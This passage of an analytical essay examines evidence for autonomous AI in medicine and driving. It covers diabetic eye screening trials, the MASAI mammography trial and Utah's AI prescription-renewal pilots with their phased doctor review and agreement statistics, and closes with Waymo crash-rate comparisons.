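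The trial was paid for by IDx, the company that made the system, and excluded anyone with blurred vision or persistent vision loss. It had no human comparator. Abràmoff and colleagues cite older studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same standard, but in different patients. An almost identical version of the software had scored 97% on a laboratory set of photographs, so moving to real clinics and a stricter standard lowered the score by about ten points. The choice of grading standard alone can make a larger difference. In a Dutch validation study described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, the system's sensitivity was 91% under one set of grading criteria and 68% under another.

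### Getting people examined

The ACCESS trial, reported in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024), measured whether patients had an eye examination at all, rather than how accurate the AI was. It randomised 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes at two sites in Baltimore. One group had the AI examination on the spot. The other got a referral to an eye care provider, with a scripted talk and a handout explaining why the examination mattered. All 81 people in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group within six months.

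The design made a 100% examination rate very likely in the AI group, because its participants were examined at the visit where they enrolled. The trial is good evidence that examining young people on the spot works better than referring them elsewhere. It is much weaker evidence for AI, because having a person remotely read photographs taken in the same clinic might have worked just as well. Wolf and colleagues considered that comparator but chose referral because it is the standard of care.

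The second outcome was follow-up with an eye care provider. In the AI group, 16 of the 25 people with a positive result went (64%), compared with 18 of 82 in the referral group (22%). These percentages aren't directly comparable because the 25 had just heard that they had eye disease, while the 82 had heard only that a routine examination was due. The 18 who went were the same 18 counted as examined in the main outcome, and none had the disease.

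A fairer comparison is how many people with eye disease reached a specialist in each group. The system was not cleared for patients this young, so a retina specialist also read every image. Against those readings, the system had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%, which implies about 10 true cases and 15 false alarms among the 25. If the 16 who followed up were typical of the 25, then six or seven young people with eye disease reached a specialist in the AI group and none did in the referral group. These numbers are tiny, but they are more informative about health than the 100% in the earlier comparison.

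Part of the benefit may come from faster results. Wolf and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which patients who got AI results immediately were 30% more likely to follow up than patients who waited three to five days for results by telemedicine.

### More patients per specialist hour

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of clinic capacity at an eye hospital in Bangladesh. Far more patients arrive there than its three retina specialists can see. The researchers randomised whole clinic days, 51 to the intervention and 54 to control, and did not tell the specialists which days were which. Eligible patients had the AI examination every day. On control days they all saw a specialist whatever the result, which makes the control group a silent trial.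 On intervention days, patients with a negative result went home without seeing a specialist.

Among patients with diabetes, the clinic completed 1.59 visits per specialist hour with the system and 1.14 without it, a gain of 40%. The whole gain came from visits that the AI completed without a specialist, which made up 331 of the 1,189 visits on AI days. The specialists worked no faster, seeing 858 patients in 763 hours on AI days and 920 patients in 819 hours on control days, or 1.12 an hour in both cases.

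The gain is still real, because the specialists saw different patients. By subtraction, they saw 695 patients with diabetes who were not eligible for the AI examination, often because they already had symptoms or a diagnosis, compared with 421 on control days. This matters in a clinic that turns people away. However, the specialists did not schedule more treatments for diabetic eye disease. They scheduled 0.61 per day with the system and 0.70 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

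Counting a negative AI result as a completed visit also assumes that the patient got care as good as a specialist would give. The system's sensitivity was 93.9% when compared with human graders, so it probably missed a few cases. As a precaution, the researchers advised the 331 patients to have a general eye examination in three months instead of the usual twelve. They report no later outcomes for these patients.

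### When a better test changes nothing

Whether screening saves anyone's sight depends on several steps in a row:

cases of sight loss prevented = people with disease × share examined × sensitivity × share who attend follow-up × share of those treated whose sight is saved

Because the terms multiply, a loss at one step can cancel a gain at another. In a hypothetical district, 1,000 people have treatable eye disease, all have the examination, and treatment saves the sight of 1 in 10 of those who get it. The district can keep its old test and have a nurse telephone everyone with a positive result, spend the nurse's salary on a more accurate test instead, or keep the old test and hire a second nurse.

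| | Old test, one nurse | New test, no nurse | Old test, two nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 90% | 75% |
| Cases found | 750 | 900 | 750 |
| Share who attend follow-up | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| People treated | 450 | 450 | 600 |
| People whose sight is saved | 45 | 45 | 60 |

The new test finds 150 more cases but saves nobody's sight, whereas the second nurse saves the sight of 15 people. An accuracy study would report only the first row and recommend the new test.

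By the same multiplication, a less accurate test can find more cases if it reaches more people. In ACCESS, only 22% of the referral group had an examination, so even a perfect eye doctor would find only 220 of 1,000 cases. A test with 87% sensitivity that reaches everyone would find 870, and if 64% of those people attended follow-up, about 557 would get care. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from adults and young people, but it is the best argument for putting IDx-DR in ordinary clinics.

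Data from routine use so far cover steps between screening and patient outcomes, such as attendance at follow-up appointments. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* reviewed six studies published between 2021 and 2024. In one American cohort, 35.5% of patients screened with AI attended follow-up within three months, compared with 12% of a comparison group. The patients were not randomised, and human graders worked alongside the AI. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* repeats the manufacturer's figure that more than 1,000 clinics use IDx-DR, but this measures adoption rather than patient outcomes.

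None of the three trials measured sight, and it appears that no trial of an autonomous eye system has. Abramoff and colleagues call their system highly effective for outcomes, but they cite a policy model that calculates vision loss from assumptions. The case that these systems preserve sight therefore depends partly on older evidence that early treatment works, and estimates of the benefit differ widely. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* puts the reduction in blindness from screening and early treatment at about 56%, while *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* credits systematic screening with preventing 95% of vision loss.

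### One radiologist or two

Sweden invites women between 40 and 74 for a mammogram every two years, as *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Most mammograms show no cancer, and radiologists are scarce, so the second reading is an obvious place to save time.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial used a program called Transpara to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. The program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes the rule). The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University, which ran the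 trial. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the program could not recall a woman for more tests or clear her.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to two readers without AI. After 19 exclusions, each group had about 53,000 women. The arrangement reduced the reading workload by 44%, which follows almost directly from the rule. Two readers make 200 readings of 100 mammograms. If the program sends 90 of the mammograms to a single reader and the other 10 to two, the total is 110 readings, or 45% fewer.

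| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled (first 80,033 participants) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives (first 80,033 participants) | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first two rows come from an interim safety analysis, for which *Augmentation or erosion?* reports detection rates of 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives the later rates of 6.4 and 5.0, a rise of 29%. The program both chose the number of readers and marked suspicious areas, so the trial can't show which of the two led to the extra detections.

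### Why more cancers found may not mean more lives saved

Suppose AI support leads radiologists to a small tumour in each of two women. One tumour would have spread within three years, and early surgery saves the woman's life. The other would have grown so slowly that the woman would have died of heart disease at 85 without knowing about it. She has an operation, and perhaps radiotherapy, that she didn't need. This is overdiagnosis, the detection of a real cancer that would never have caused harm. Doctors often can't tell the two tumours apart when they find them, and both count as successes in a detection rate.

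The expert panel argues that the extra cancers found in MASAI suggest a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Invasive cancers are more worrying than abnormal cells that have stayed inside the milk ducts. But a slow-growing tumour that would never have caused trouble is also likely to be small and confined to the breast, so these features can't rule out overdiagnosis.

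Even large observational studies have the same difficulty. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that cancer detection rose with AI from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 in a German study of 463,094 women, and from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 in Denmark's national programme. These results make it more credible that AI support finds extra cancers in ordinary clinics, but they don't show how many of those cancers needed to be found.

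### Cancers between screening rounds

An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that a doctor diagnoses before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). These cancers are usually found because the woman has symptoms, so a program can reduce their number only by finding tumours that would soon have become noticeable. This makes the number of interval cancers a better test of screening than the number of cancers found, which also rises when screening finds harmless tumours.

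Interval cancers were MASAI's primary outcome. ReachMD reports that the trial set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the upper end of the interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the other group's had to stay below 1.20. Epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) gives the ratio as 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial passed narrowly. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. By a rough calculation, two more in the AI group would have pushed the upper end past 1.20.

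MASAI passed narrowly because there were few interval cancers. This is no sign of harm, since the estimate favours AI, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI support reduces later diagnoses by 12%, which is a stronger claim than the trial allows. The trial does support the more modest claim that programmes can drop most second readings without a large rise in missed cancers, which may be enough for a country short of radiologists. Epocrates also reports an encouraging result, that the AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive, larger or of more aggressive types.

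The rise in sensitivity looks like firmer evidence because it was statistically significant (p = 0.031). But sensitivity in screening is a ratio of the two kinds of cancer:

sensitivity = found at screening / (found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI, sensitivity is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Detecting more harmless tumours would also raise this figure. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%, so about two thirds of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening.

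Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, or about 0.6 at the favourable end of the confidence interval. Most of the extra cancers therefore would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have appeared at the next screening round or later, and some perhaps never. The AI group should have fewer cancers in later rounds if most of the extra cancers were found early, but not if they were overdiagnosed. The trial's published results don't yet show which is the case, and they don't include deaths from breast cancer.

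Interval cancers are also hard to reduce, because some are invisible or don't yet exist at the time of screening. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian comparison of two versions of Transpara, the newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given that score barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. A test that included only cancers radiologists had already found would have shown a clear improvement.

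### How often accuracy becomes health

*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026), a review of 54 randomised trials not described above, comes closest to a general answer. The reviewers classed 40 trials (74%) as positive, nine as neutral, four as mixed and one as negative. But they count diagnostic accuracy as a clinical outcome, and they acknowledge that several positive results concern intermediate measures or how much people used a program, so the 74% is not the share of trials in which AI improved patients' health. The trials of AI in colonoscopy, for example, counted growths found or missed, which, like counts of breast cancers, don't show whether patients' health improved. The totals are also a little uncertain, since the review's results for 15 decision-support trials add up to 16.

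In several trials, AI systems performed their tasks well but did not significantly improve patients' care or health. In Denmark, a program that analysed emergency calls identified cardiac arrests with 85% sensitivity, but dispatchers often ignored its alerts. They recognised 93.7% of arrests with the program and 90.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. An American program helped add 4.6 times as many missing diagnoses to patients' records, but later measures of care quality did not improve significantly. The review still counts that trial as positive because its primary outcome was the completeness of the records. In another trial, software cut the time doctors spent reading the charts of children with asthma from 11.3 minutes to 3.5, without a significant change in asthma attacks.

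A system that acts alone, like IDx-DR, avoids the problem of doctors ignoring its advice. Its benefit still depends on patients attending the next appointment and the clinic having room for them.

A few trials measured deaths. In a Taiwanese trial of 15,965 hospital patients, the doctors treating one group received alerts from a program that read heart tracings. After 90 days, 3.6% of those patients had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. An American trial of decision support for pneumonia found 38% lower odds of death within 30 days, but Ceccarelli and colleagues rate it at high risk of bias. The median follow-up across the 54 trials was about 12 weeks, which is too short to detect a change in blindness or in deaths from breast cancer.

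## Prescriptions issued by AI in Utah

Utah has agreements with several companies that let their AI systems issue prescriptions within fixed limits. The Doctronic refill pilot is the best documented. Unlike the trials of insulin pumps and screening, it has no comparison group, so most evidence about it comes from doctors who read the system's decisions and record whether they agree.

### From request to pharmacy

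The Utah Department of Commerce published the Doctronic agreement under the heading "draft", but the parties signed it in October 2025. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, describes the steps for renewing a prescription. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks them against Surescripts, a network that records the prescriptions pharmacies have filled. It then asks the patient whether the drug still works, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If the answers fit its guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, marked as coming from an AI.

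The system sends a case to a Utah-licensed doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the patient's condition looks complex or suggests a problem with the drug. A patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist can refer any renewal to one. The system may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients get a limited number of renewals before they must see a clinician.

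Some patients drop out of this process without reaching a doctor. If the system can't match the patient's name or read the prescription, it tells them it can't help and gives them an email address for technical support. These patients may well run out of tablets, but an analysis that covers only renewals and escalations would miss them.

The list of permitted drugs has 192 entries, from vitamin E to blood thinners. The state's claim that the list leaves out drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring is only roughly true. The list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and five statins, which lower cholesterol. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) names kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins. A full medical record would contain those test results, whereas Surescripts shows only which drugs the patient collected.

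The system therefore relies heavily on what patients tell it. The list also includes two drugs for Alzheimer's disease, and people who take them may not remember their side effects. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), the board's chair said in May that an AI's interpretation is only as good as its information, and that patients leave things out, sometimes on purpose.

### 250 patients or 250 per drug group

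Under the signed agreement, doctors review every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription is issued (phase one). For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after the prescription is issued (phase two). They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month (phase three). Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a 10% sample, but the agreement requires doctors to review every case.

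Some accounts gave a different number for phase one. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, for example, describes doctors reviewing the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The signed agreement has no such rule, but the state has since adopted a very similar one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

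The office describes the old limit as 250 prescriptions in total, although the agreement sets the limit in patients. The two counts can differ a lot because one patient may renew several drugs. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many users come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription.

The new rule improves on the old one, under which 250 renewals of allergy tablets and skin creams could have cleared the system to renew blood thinners without prior review. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, doctors will review about 2,250 prescriptions in advance, 250 for each class, instead of 250 in total. The groups are still broad. The cardiovascular class has about 40 drugs, so 250 prescriptions would average about six per drug, and a few common drugs would probably account for most of them.

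### Results after five months

Utah published its first results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests.

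| System's decision | First doctor's view | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Overcautious | 87 |

Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Without that number, readers cannot tell how precise the percentages are. With 200 requests, for example, the 91% would be based on 144 recommended renewals and have a 95% interval of about 85% to 95%.

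The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. Both kinds of finding suit their employer, since agreement supports moving to phase two and a verdict of "overcautious" supports approving more requests. Adam Oskowitz, the other co-founder, said the company could tune the system to approve more. The state responded that caution is welcome in a new system and that it isn't rushing to reduce it. The state has also started an independent review, which should be more informative if the new reviewers don't see Doctronic's verdicts first.

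A second doctor reviewed the 9% of renewals for which the first wanted more information, and in most cases saw no need for it. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it gives a figure of 97%. But the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. If two doctors each objected to a random 9% of renewals, 99% would have approval from at least one doctor, but only 83% would have approval from both.

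Agreement is also easy to reach when most requests are routine. If "overcautious" counts as a vote to renew, the doctors favoured renewal in 742 of every 1,000 requests. A program that approved every request without reading it would therefore have agreed with them 74% of the time, compared with 85% for Doctronic's system. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for agreement by chance, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it is

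kappa = (0.848 − 0.607) / (1 − 0.607) ≈ 0.61

The 0.607 is the agreement expected if the system and the doctors had each kept their own renewal rates but chosen which cases to renew independently of each other. On this evidence the system clearly distinguishes between cases, though less well than one would think from the 91% or 97% figures.

A more basic limitation is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new painkiller, the doctor would have no reason to object, and the case would count as agreement. Phoning a random sample of patients and taking their histories again would catch this kind of error, which rereading the transcript cannot reveal.

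About three months in, the Utah Department of Commerce had heard of no serious incidents from Doctronic or the public. Doctronic had rated the possible harm in each disagreement as no higher than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, which the department considered unlikely to harm ordinary users. The state has removed two drugs from the list since the launch: flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, which is part of a headache medicine. The memorandum had recommended dropping flecainide and other drugs of its type after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns.

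The pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began. The agreement expires in October 2026, and the state office would have to approve any extension.

### What the doctor's review hides

In phase one, the system and a doctor jointly decide whether to renew a prescription. For 3% of the renewals the system recommended, neither of two doctors found the renewal appropriate. Presumably none of these reached a pharmacy, but all of them would have if the system had acted alone. Nobody knows how those patients would have fared, and the absence of serious incidents in phase one provides no evidence about that.

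The table applies the rule of three to each phase of the signed agreement. For phase three it assumes 1,000 renewals a month.

| Phase | Cases a doctor reads | 95% upper bound if none shows harm | Whose decisions patients receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 250 | 1.2% | System and doctor together |
| Two | 1,000 | 0.3% | System, with a doctor able to correct it soon after |
| Three | 50 to 100 a month | 3% to 6% for each month | System alone, for most patients |

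Phase two is a better test of the system, but it still doesn't show what happens when nobody checks the prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the state's letter to the medical board, says that a clinician must review each prescription soon after the system issues it. This is obviously the right thing to do, since a doctor who spots a bad renewal the next morning can telephone the patient before much harm is done.

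Most patients receive the system's unchecked decisions only in phase three, when doctors read the fewest cases. After a year at 1,000 renewals a month, doctors would have read 600 to 1,200, lowering the upper bound to between 0.25% and 0.5%. But if an error affected ten patients in one month, a 10% sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time. The state would then depend on patients or pharmacists reporting the harm to the company.

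A doctor who reviews a renewal the next day can judge whether the decision was reasonable, but can't know whether the patient will have a fall or a stroke three weeks later. Unless someone follows up with the patients, the bounds in the table apply only to errors visible in the file.

The agreement does little to fill this gap. Its benchmarks for phases one and two are rates of approval, agreement, successful transmission and escalation. Phase three adds patient satisfaction and the time from request to pharmacy. "Clinical outcomes" appear in an annual review in phase three, although the agreement lasts only twelve months. In its three-month update, the state acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because most outcome measures were scheduled for later phases. Putting safety first is sensible, but recording hospital visits during phase one would have provided a baseline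 without delaying anything.

### Agreement as a pass mark

Doctronic's agreement lists concordance as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric prescriptions under a later agreement, must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and 99% on the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. That allows at most four disagreements in the first 250. Both Doctronic's 91% and the more generous 97% would fall short of Legion's first threshold.

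Nolla Health's acne pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, gives its system wider authority over much safer drugs. The system scores a patient's acne from photographs, asks for a medical history and writes a new prescription for one of eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages: review before issue for the first 100 patients, weekly review after issue for the next 400, and then monthly checks of at least 10% of prescriptions. If nobody is harmed, the rule of three gives upper bounds on the rate of harm of 3% for the first stage and 0.75% for the second. A physician chosen by the medical board oversees the reviews, so they are more independent than in Doctronic's first five months.

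The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires two independent doctors to approve each prescription in the first stage. Before Nolla can apply to move to the next stage, its system must reach at least 95% agreement with the doctors and miss no hard stops, the rules that block or escalate patients who are pregnant, under 18 or severely affected. If a severe adverse event occurs, Nolla must report it within 24 hours, and the pilot returns to full review by doctors. The office says the benchmark covers "hundreds of cases", which is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients unless each patient contributes several cases.

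If the test does use 100 cases and the doctors agree with 95 of them, the uncertainty is considerable. For an observed share p in n cases, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) is

[ p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n² ) ] / (1 + 3.84/n)

With p = 0.95 and n = 100, this gives

(0.969 ± 0.047) / 1.038 = 88.8% to 97.8%

A system that disagrees with doctors about one prescription in nine could still score 95. A system whose true agreement rate is 93% would pass the test by luck 29% of the time. Nolla claims more than 96% agreement in its internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. A system with a true rate of 96% would still fail about one test in five.

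The rule about hard stops tests the system only on patients who should trigger one, so it is less strict than it sounds. If five of the first 100 patients are pregnant or have severe acne and the system stops all five, the true miss rate could still be as high as 45%. Doctors could test the hard stops much more thoroughly before launch with a few hundred invented patients who should all be refused.

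An agreement rate also depends on how strictly the reviewers define agreement. Deseret News (2026) reports Doctronic's claim that its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time. The company's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care video visits in which the treatment plan "aligned" in 99.2% of cases, although the leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Either different diagnoses often led to the same treatment plan, or the test for alignment was loose. The study is weak evidence for the pilot because it covered urgent care rather than renewals and both of Doctronic's co-founders helped write it.

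The state has a reasonable reply to criticism of the 91%. It reports in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, that reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with one another. It would be unfair to demand more agreement from a program than doctors achieve among themselves. But doctors' disagreements with the program could still be more serious than their disagreements with one another, even if they are equally frequent.

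Nolla's pilot could measure patient outcomes, which would be more useful than measuring agreement. Patients check in weekly, and those who aren't improving move to a clinician, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The monthly reports to the state include outcomes as well as patient numbers. However, people tend to seek treatment when their acne is at its worst, so many would improve over the next month anyway. Without a comparison group, the company could mistake that improvement for an effect of its prescriptions.

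### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the system was live. On 20 April it asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing mainly that each renewal is a clinical decision. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) likewise argues that renewals aren't administrative work safe enough to automate. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter.

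The state refused the next day. It argued mainly that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. It also objected that the board had written the letter outside a public meeting. In May, the board members present at a public meeting voted unanimously to ratify the letter and to hold a joint meeting with the AI office.

The state's argument is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it doesn't support phases two and three. The American College of Physicians makes the more precise demand, urging the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without clear, independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective. Under that position, phase one could continue while researchers gathered the evidence.

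The state's May memorandum gives a stronger defence, based on how renewals work elsewhere. Covering doctors often approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's permission. If ordinary renewals involve this little review, the board is comparing Doctronic with a careful reassessment that many patients don't get.

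This is a fair point about the comparator, but the memorandum acknowledges that it has little national data on how closely doctors review each renewal. It also acknowledges that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot targets, and that a pharmacist or emergency doctor at least sees the patient. Both sides are therefore making claims about usual care in Utah that nobody has tested by measuring it, as a control group would.

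The memorandum discussed requiring access to each patient's medical record but rejected the idea, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and note why any patients decline. It also proposed extra questions before each renewal of a blood thinner, with a doctor's visit at about day 90.

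Another argument in the memorandum is that failing to take medication is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. Easier renewals could prevent only some of these. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to "friction", but his examples include being unable to afford the drug, which a faster renewal doesn't fix. The pilot might still save lives, but the national total is of little use in estimating how many.

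Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford who also sits on the state's advisory group, takes a position between the board and the company. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she accepts that cost and distance keep many patients from renewing prescriptions and that the pilot deserves analysis rather than dismissal. According to TechTarget, she criticizes the contract as unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures someone. She also warns that vendors may make significant changes to an approved system with less scrutiny than it first received.

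The criticism about accountability was well founded. The state's review found that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The memorandum proposed deleting the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The state now says companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry insurance or insure themselves. Liability also affects the quality of the evidence, because a company that pays for injuries has a reason to look for errors early, but also a reason not to publicise them.

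### Measuring adherence and hospital visits

A randomised trial in Kenya, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, indicates how large a trial of outcomes has to be. It tested AI Consult, a program that advises clinicians, in more than 9,600 patients. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in one group and 2.0% in the other. If the groups were of equal size and the patients independent, the 95% margin of error on that difference is

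1.96 × √( 0.022 × 0.978/4,800 + 0.020 × 0.980/4,800 ) ≈ 0.0057

This is about 0.6 percentage points, nearly three times the difference itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 points, a trial would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.022 × 0.978 + 0.020 × 0.980) / 0.002² ≈ 81,000

patients in each group. A trial of advice can't show what a program would do alone, but the same arithmetic applies to a refill system whose errors rarely put anyone in hospital.

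A trial of refills could randomly assign people who ask Doctronic for a renewal to one of two groups. The system would decide the requests of one half. The service would forward the requests of the other half to the patient's own clinic, or to a video doctor if the patient has no clinic. Everyone in the trial would have chosen to use the service, so the self-selection that the state raises as a concern in its memorandum could not bias the comparison, though it would limit whom the results apply to.

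Inviting a random half of all patients whose prescriptions were running out would cover a wider population. But if only a fifth of those invited used the service, any effect averaged over everyone invited would be a fifth as large, and the trial would need 25 times as many people to detect it.

Adherence is the easier outcome to measure. Pharmacy records show when each patient collected tablets, so researchers can calculate the share of days over six months on which the patient had a supply. If this share has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across patients, detecting a gain of 3 points takes about 1,090 people per group. This is feasible for a pilot that already planned to enrol 1,250 people in its first two phases. The records must cover every pharmacy, because the comparison group will fill its prescriptions in many places.

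Having tablets on more days would benefit patients only if the tablets were still right for them. The main safety outcome should therefore be emergency visits and hospital admissions for any reason over the same six months, taken from hospital or insurance records for both groups. Doctors could instead judge which visits the drug caused. That would be more specific, but they might look harder for a drug error if they knew an AI had issued the prescription.

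Suppose 2% of people have such a visit and the true rate is the same in both groups. The trial would then need about 12,300 people in each group to show that the AI group's rate is no more than half a percentage point higher, a margin that would still allow a quarter more hospital visits. A trial of this size is too large for a single start-up's pilot, but several states or companies could run one together if they used the same outcome definitions.

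Escalation makes a real difference between the groups harder to detect. If the system hands 28% of requests to doctors, those patients get much the same care in both groups, so an effect on the other 72% looks smaller in the full comparison. Detecting it takes about 1.9 times as many people as it would without escalation. Excluding the escalated patients would be worse, because researchers wouldn't know which patients to exclude from the comparison group. They could find out by running the system on that group's requests without acting on its decisions, then compare only the patients in each group whose prescriptions the system renewed or would have renewed.

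Utah could also randomise when the doctor reviews each case, much as Wilkinson and colleagues randomised whether people with insulin pumps had to enter their meals. Once a medication group reached phase two, every patient would have the same AI interview, then be randomly assigned to have a doctor read the case before or after the renewal went out. For drugs with little risk, such as allergy tablets, the later review could wait several weeks, so that some patients received the system's decision without a quick correction. The existing agreement already requires doctors to read all these cases, so the main extra cost would be following up the patients.

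## Driverless cars and human crash rates

By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Those miles are enough to show that the cars have a far lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, but too few to show much about deaths.

### What the car may do alone

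Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on the standard scale of driving automation. The car does all the driving and nobody has to be ready to take over, but it may drive only in specified conditions. They stay inside service areas in particular cities that the company has already mapped in detail. Until the end of 2024, the driverless cars also stayed off freeways. Waymo later added freeways, then paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 to fix how the cars handle construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. None of the five cities in Waymo's safety figures gets much snow, so the figures provide almost no evidence about driving in it.

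A driverless car can refer a situation its software can't handle to a remote worker. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) point out in *Rise of the machines* that federal crash reports don't distinguish remote workers who advise the car from those who control it. A crash rate therefore describes the combined performance of the cars and their remote staff.

Waymo's figures rightly leave out miles driven with a safety driver at the wheel. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that supervised test cars in San Francisco crashed about as often as human drivers, but that rate doesn't show how many more crashes the cars would have had without safety drivers.

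### Why nobody randomises the trips

A ride-hailing app that offers both human drivers and robotaxis could randomly assign trips to one or the other. Uber's app already offers both in Austin and Atlanta, but nobody appears to have published such a trial.

For injuries, size isn't the obstacle. Waymo puts the rate of crashes with any injury at 0.67 per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large, a trial would need

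(1.96 + 1.28)² × (3.77 + 0.67) / (3.77 − 0.67)² ≈ 4.9

million miles in each group. Waymo's cars drove 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. A trial of serious injuries would need about 58 million miles per group, and a trial of deaths would need billions.

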